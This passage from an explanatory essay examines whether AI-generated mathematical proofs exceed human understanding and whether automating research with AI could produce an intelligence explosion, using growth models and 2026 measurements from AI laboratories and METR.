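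The Unique Games proof is a better candidate for something people would have missed, given Moshkovitz's reaction to the construction. But she suspects there may be another proof based on a more natural code, so people might have reached the theorem another way even if nobody would have thought of the alien construction.

How much the machine did by itself also varies. According to Torres, Alpöge spent months guiding Claude towards the Riemann proof, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. So we can't treat the Riemann proof as something only a machine could have found.

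It's also becoming harder to find out what people could have done unaided, because once a machine has solved a problem, nobody can work on it as if it were still open. In a September post, Tao (2026) worried that an AI solution to Navier–Stokes could "contaminate" the problem as a source of further advances. Such a solution would also contaminate the problem as a test of human ability.

### How much do these cases prove?

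Apart from the self-taught game programs, these systems learned from vast amounts of human writing. That writing included methods that people invented, and the systems express their results in human notation. The Riemann proof also had to match the definitions in Lean's library, which people chose. A system with this background will probably produce ideas that people can follow, even if other minds could have very different ones. AlphaZero learned without human games, but people invented chess and had studied it for centuries before the grandmasters tried AlphaZero's puzzles.

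People also choose which results to study. Tao chose to explain a three-line counterexample because it looked possible to explain. Suppose people try to understand 20 of OpenAI's 372 results and succeed with 18. That would be a 90% success rate, but if they had picked the easiest results, we would learn very little from it about the other 352.

Failures to understand are just as hard to interpret, because people have had little time. In early December, everything OpenAI released in October was only two months old, and the Riemann proof was two weeks old. Human proofs can take much longer than that to understand. Experts needed about three years to work through the proof of the Poincaré conjecture that Grigori Perelman posted in 2002 and 2003. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge's written version runs to 60,000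 pages, which would take more than 16 years to read at ten pages a day. That length is a good reason not to expect anyone to have understood the proof by now, but it doesn't show that the ideas are beyond human understanding.

Mathematicians have also coped with proofs that no single person could take in. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, fills more than 10,000 pages by about a hundred authors. They divided it into parts that specialists could master, and other mathematicians use the resulting list of groups without reading the whole proof. A machine's proof would be harder to handle if it couldn't be divided like this.

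The prediction that some discoveries will stay beyond human understanding has not come true so far, but it hasn't been severely tested either. In every case where people have had time and a decent explanation, they have understood a good deal. This makes it less likely that machines like today's already contain many ideas that people can't grasp. It is much weaker evidence about a mind that had never learned from people.

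### What would an ungraspable result look like?

A proof that machines could understand but people could not would have to be correct, which a computer could check. It would also need to contain an idea. If a proof consists of a billion separate cases with nothing in common, there is nothing to grasp, and the machine that produced it doesn't understand it any better than we do. We could tell that a proof contained an idea if a program that learned the idea from another program could then solve problems it couldn't solve before.

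People would then have to keep failing to use the idea even after years of study, with clear explanations, patient AI tutors and the freedom to divide the work among themselves. If a few people learned it very slowly, the difference would only be one of degree.

Researchers could adapt the AlphaZero experiment to look for a limit on what people can understand. They could find concepts that a second program learns easily, teach them to strong players for a year instead of a few sessions, and give a comparison group the same amount of ordinary practice. Suppose the players mastered 45 of 50 concepts, but none of them did better than the comparison group on the other five. Those five would be much better evidence of a limit than anything in the original study, especially if new teaching methods didn't help either. Even then, someone might later find a way to explain them.

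The Riemann proof may eventually provide a test too. If graduate students are learning it from a textbook in 20 years, it will be one of many results that once seemed impossibly difficult. It would be much more worrying for human understanding if, by then, machines had used its central estimate to prove dozens of other theorems while people still had only Lean's verification to rely on.

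## Does invention speed up once machines can replace human researchers?

In 1965 the British mathematician Irving John Good argued that invention would speed up once machines could replace human researchers. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could in turn improve on itself. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", in a passage reproduced in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*.

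Good's argument gives a reason to expect machines to keep improving, but not to expect the improvement to be fast or large. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine is better than the last, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Yudkowsky therefore treats Good's argument as a question about "cognitive reinvestment", or how much extra thinking ability a mind gains by working on improving minds.

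The argument also doesn't require machines far more capable than people. Raising and training a human researcher takes about 25 years, while a company can copy a program in minutes if it has a computer to run it on. Once machines can do research without people, the amount of research no longer depends on the number of people. So the point at which machines can replace human researchers could matter a great deal, even if machines differ from people only in degree.

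### The condition for acceleration

In the idea equation, the growth rate of technology *A* is proportional to *S*^λ × *A*^(−β), where *S* is research effort, λ reflects how much extra research helps, and β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. While people do the research, *S* depends mainly on the size of the population and the share who become researchers.

Machine researchers can tie *S* to *A*. Take AI software, and let *A* be how efficiently it uses computer chips. If efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many machine researchers on the chips it already has. *S* then grows in proportion to *A*, and the equation becomes

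growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, each improvement adds more than enough research to make up for ideas getting harder to find, and growth accelerates. If λ is smaller, growth slows even though machines do all the research.

When λ − β is 0.1, doubling *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. When λ − β is −0.1, each doubling takes about 7% more time than the last. The table shows how many years a given number of doublings takes if the first takes one year.

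| Doublings | λ − β = 0.1 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 13.9 |
| 20 | 11.2 | 20 | 41.8 |
| 40 | 14.0 | 40 | 209 |

The three cases would be hard to tell apart for the first few doublings. But in the accelerating case, all the later doublings together take less than 15 years, however many there are. No real technology can double infinitely often, so the equation has to stop applying before those years are over.

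Whether the condition holds depends on the field. Bloom and colleagues' main estimates of β are 0.2 for computer chips and 3.1 for the American economy, though the figure for the economy falls to 2.5 if they assume faster wage growth. With the main estimates and a λ of 1, λ − β is 0.8 for chips and −2.1 for the economy. If *S* is proportional to *A*, each doubling of *A* would then take 43% less time than the last for chips, but more than four times as long for the economy. Doublings in the economy could take less time than this if some of its growing output were spent on more machine researchers, since *S* would then grow faster than *A*.

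### Estimates for software

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) looked at how much past research had improved AI algorithms. They concluded that if AI automated this research, the feedback could be strong enough to outweigh diminishing returns, even without more chips.

This requires λ ÷ β to be above 1. A follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, considers values from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. If the values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the ratio has about a 58% chance of being above 1. The paper's overall guess is a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

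So the central estimate is only slightly above the threshold for acceleration. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and λ − β is 0.1, as in the first column of the table. The estimates are also hard to make, because AI companies hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time. If some of the progress that economists credit to the researchers came from the chips, the true ratio is lower.

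### Scarce chips and slow experiments

AI research needs chips both to run machine researchers and to test ideas. Suppose research effort depends equally on thinking and experiments, so that it is proportional to √(thinking × experiments). Doubling the number of machine researchers without adding experiments then raises effort by only 41%. In the example above, holding experiments fixed cuts λ from 0.6 to 0.3, which is less than β, so each doubling takes 15% more time than the last instead of 7% less time.

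Eth and Davidson think there may be ways round this, because more efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If every doubling of efficiency lets a laboratory run twice as many experiments on the same chips, thinking and experiments both double, and λ returns to 0.6. This works only if researchers can learn what they need from those experiments. If they have to test ideas on models close to the size of the largest, and the largest models keep growing, each experiment may not need less computing power at all.

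Training a new model also takes months. If each training run takes three months, a laboratory can produce at most four successive generations a year, however fast its machines work. It could use better algorithms to shorten the runs, but it would give up some of the improvement it might have got from longer ones.

Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed most to recent growth in AI abilities, but that computing power is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Better algorithms can therefore be the main source of progress while chips limit how quickly people or machines find them. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and has access to data that outsiders don't.

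### A century in a decade

Invention could speed up greatly without accelerating forever. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Their main reason is that the total amount of thinking AI does is growing far faster than the amount people do. Once the two are about equal, the world's research effort would start growing at roughly the same rate as AI's thinking.

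We can use the idea equation to estimate how much research this would take. At 2% a year, a century of progress makes technology about seven times as advanced. If λ is 1 and β is 2, the next 1% improvement is then about 52 times as hard as it was at the start. Fitting that century of progress into ten years also requires a growth rate ten times as high, so by the end of the decade the world would need over 500 times its original research effort. Machine researchers would supply this if their total effort started out equal to that of people and then doubled every year for nine years.

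The calculation counts only research effort, though, and more effort doesn't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. MacAskill and Moorhouse could reply that better simulations would make some trials unnecessary, and that laboratories could run many more experiments at once. This seems reasonable for designing materials or software, but less convincing for learning what a drug does to people over 20 years, at least until someone can simulate a human body accurately.

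Magnus Vinding thinks Good's argument is wrong to focus on the intelligence of one designer, because growth comes from a whole economy of tools and skills. A machine that prints the most advanced computer chips, for example, contains around 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. A brilliant new design for it would be of little use until those suppliers could make the parts, and they need mines, power stations and people who know how to run them. So making one part of this economy much cleverer might not make the whole grow much faster.

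His point is strongest for technologies that need new factories, and weaker for software that runs on existing chips. It also gets weaker as machines take over more of the economy. If machines could do the research, run the mines and build the factories, the tools and skills that growth depends on would improve too. That would require automating much more than research, and it would probably come later.

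### What the laboratories measured in 2026

By 2026 AI companies were using their own models to do much of their research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad instruction under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by how long they would take a person and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

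If Claude did that 26% instantly and didn't help with anything else, people would still have to do the other 74%, so the work would go about 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also helps with tasks that people lead, so the real effect could be larger.

OpenAI measured how often its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, succeed at the work researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the November results. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents were much better at watching training runs for problems (79%) than at writing the code that runs finished models for users (25%). OpenAI warned that part of the rise could come from researchers choosing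 more suitable tasks to hand over.

An agent that succeeds on 46% of tasks can save time even if people have to check all its work. Suppose a researcher gives it ten three-hour tasks and spends 20 minutes checking each. The successes save about 14 hours and the checking takes just over three, so the researcher saves roughly a third of the 30 hours. If checking took an hour and a half per task, the researcher would lose time overall.

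Researchers still made most of the important choices. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), found that high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what agents wrote. But this may be changing. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but that its agent Codex helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

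In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, reached a different conclusion. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although machines were automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the code.

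Yet on 29 November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that he did not claim the process runs without people. His remark may reflect changes since October, when the first of the four Gemini 4 models came out. He may also have been using a looser standard, since AI can help a great deal with each new model without speeding up overall progress beyond its earlier trend. Releasing four models in five weeks isn't good evidence of a speed-up either, because a company can release the same improvements in smaller steps.

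### An outside estimate

The best evidence of a speed-up comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index combining many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration still under way.

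The estimate is quite uncertain. Different ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. Most of the tests have clear answers, so the results may be a poor guide to messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore have to take much of the case for AI's role on trust.

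AI progress has also sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, around when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. A new method can speed up progress without AI contributing to the research. METR found that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the latest acceleration, but it thought factors other than AI had probably mattered in late 2025.

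Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall rate of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Suppose that more computing power and better software each contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total while computing power still contributes one unit, software has to contribute three. If experiments matter as much as thinking, tripling software progress through thinking alone takes nine times as much thinking. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra estimates a roughly tenfold speed-up, with wide uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

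Other estimates are quite different. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* roughly estimates that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, and contrasts this with an Anthropic claim that implies around 40 times. With estimates this far apart, researchers' reports of how much more they get done aren't enough to work out how much progress has sped up.

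Cotra's figure can also support the sceptics. If researchers work ten times as fast but progress has only doubled, something other than thinking is limiting it. A doubled rate of progress also doesn't show that λ is greater than β, because over a single year a one-off rise to a new steady rate would look much like the beginning of an explosion. To tell them apart, researchers would need to see whether the rate keeps rising while the supply of chips does not.

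### Where scientific work now backs up

Outside AI companies, more of the work involves physical experiments. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

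A growing backlog of untested ideas doesn't necessarily mean that the extra ideas are wasted. Suppose a laboratory thinks of ten hypotheses a month and can test eight. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses to twenty, the backlog grows by twelve a month instead of two. But if AI also helps choose the best eight to test, so that two turn out to be right instead of one, the laboratory makes twice as many discoveries with the same equipment.

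The survey relies on what scientists remember and believe, and two of the organisations behind it, Google and Google DeepMind, sell AI. That might have inflated the reported time savings, but it less obviously explains the backlog. The Decoder reports the same problem in AI research, where human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

### All at once or gradually?

Machines have been taking over research one task at a time rather than replacing researchers all at once, and each task they take over speeds research up a little. The table shows how much faster research would go if AI did a given share of the work and people did the rest at their normal speed.

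| Share of work that AI does | AI ten times as fast as people | AI takes almost no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | Limited only by experiments and chips |

If machines are ten times as fast as people, automating the last 1% of research makes hardly any difference to its speed. If they are thousands of times as fast, people slow down almost all of the work until the very end, and replacing them could cause a jump. How abrupt the change is therefore depends as much on how fast the machines are as on when they can do everything.

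Delays outside the researchers' control would make the jump smaller. If experiments take up a tenth of the original research time and can't be sped up, progress can be at most ten times as fast, even after machines have replaced everyone. Machines might also find ways to avoid tasks they are bad at, rather than learn to do them. For example, a machine that is bad at choosing which ideas to test could test many of them instead, but this works only if experiments are cheap.

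*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. It also finds that existing tests are not enough to forecast how automated AI research will develop. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is evidence against an imminent slowdown, but bottlenecks often become obvious only after people have removed earlier ones.

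### Reaching the end of a finite tree sooner

Machine researchers may speed up invention, but they don't make the tech tree any larger. If there is a limit to what software can do, they will reach it sooner and then run out of improvements to make. For example, if physics and mathematics allowed at most a millionfold gain in efficiency (about 20 doublings), the accelerating case in the first table would reach that limit in 11 years and the slowing case in 42, and both would end with the same software.

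The same applies to technology as a whole. Suppose a finite technology tree holds 10,000 years of work at today's speed, and machines double the speed of research every decade. The first decade covers ten years of that work, the second 20 and the third 40. After ten decades, the total would be 10,230 years, so the machines would reach technological maturity in about a century. In practice, invention would probably slow before the end, because the last few improvements to any technology tend to be the hardest.

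In this example, about half of all possible inventions would appear in the final decade. People living then would see technology improving faster than ever before, and could easily take that as a sign that progress would never stop.
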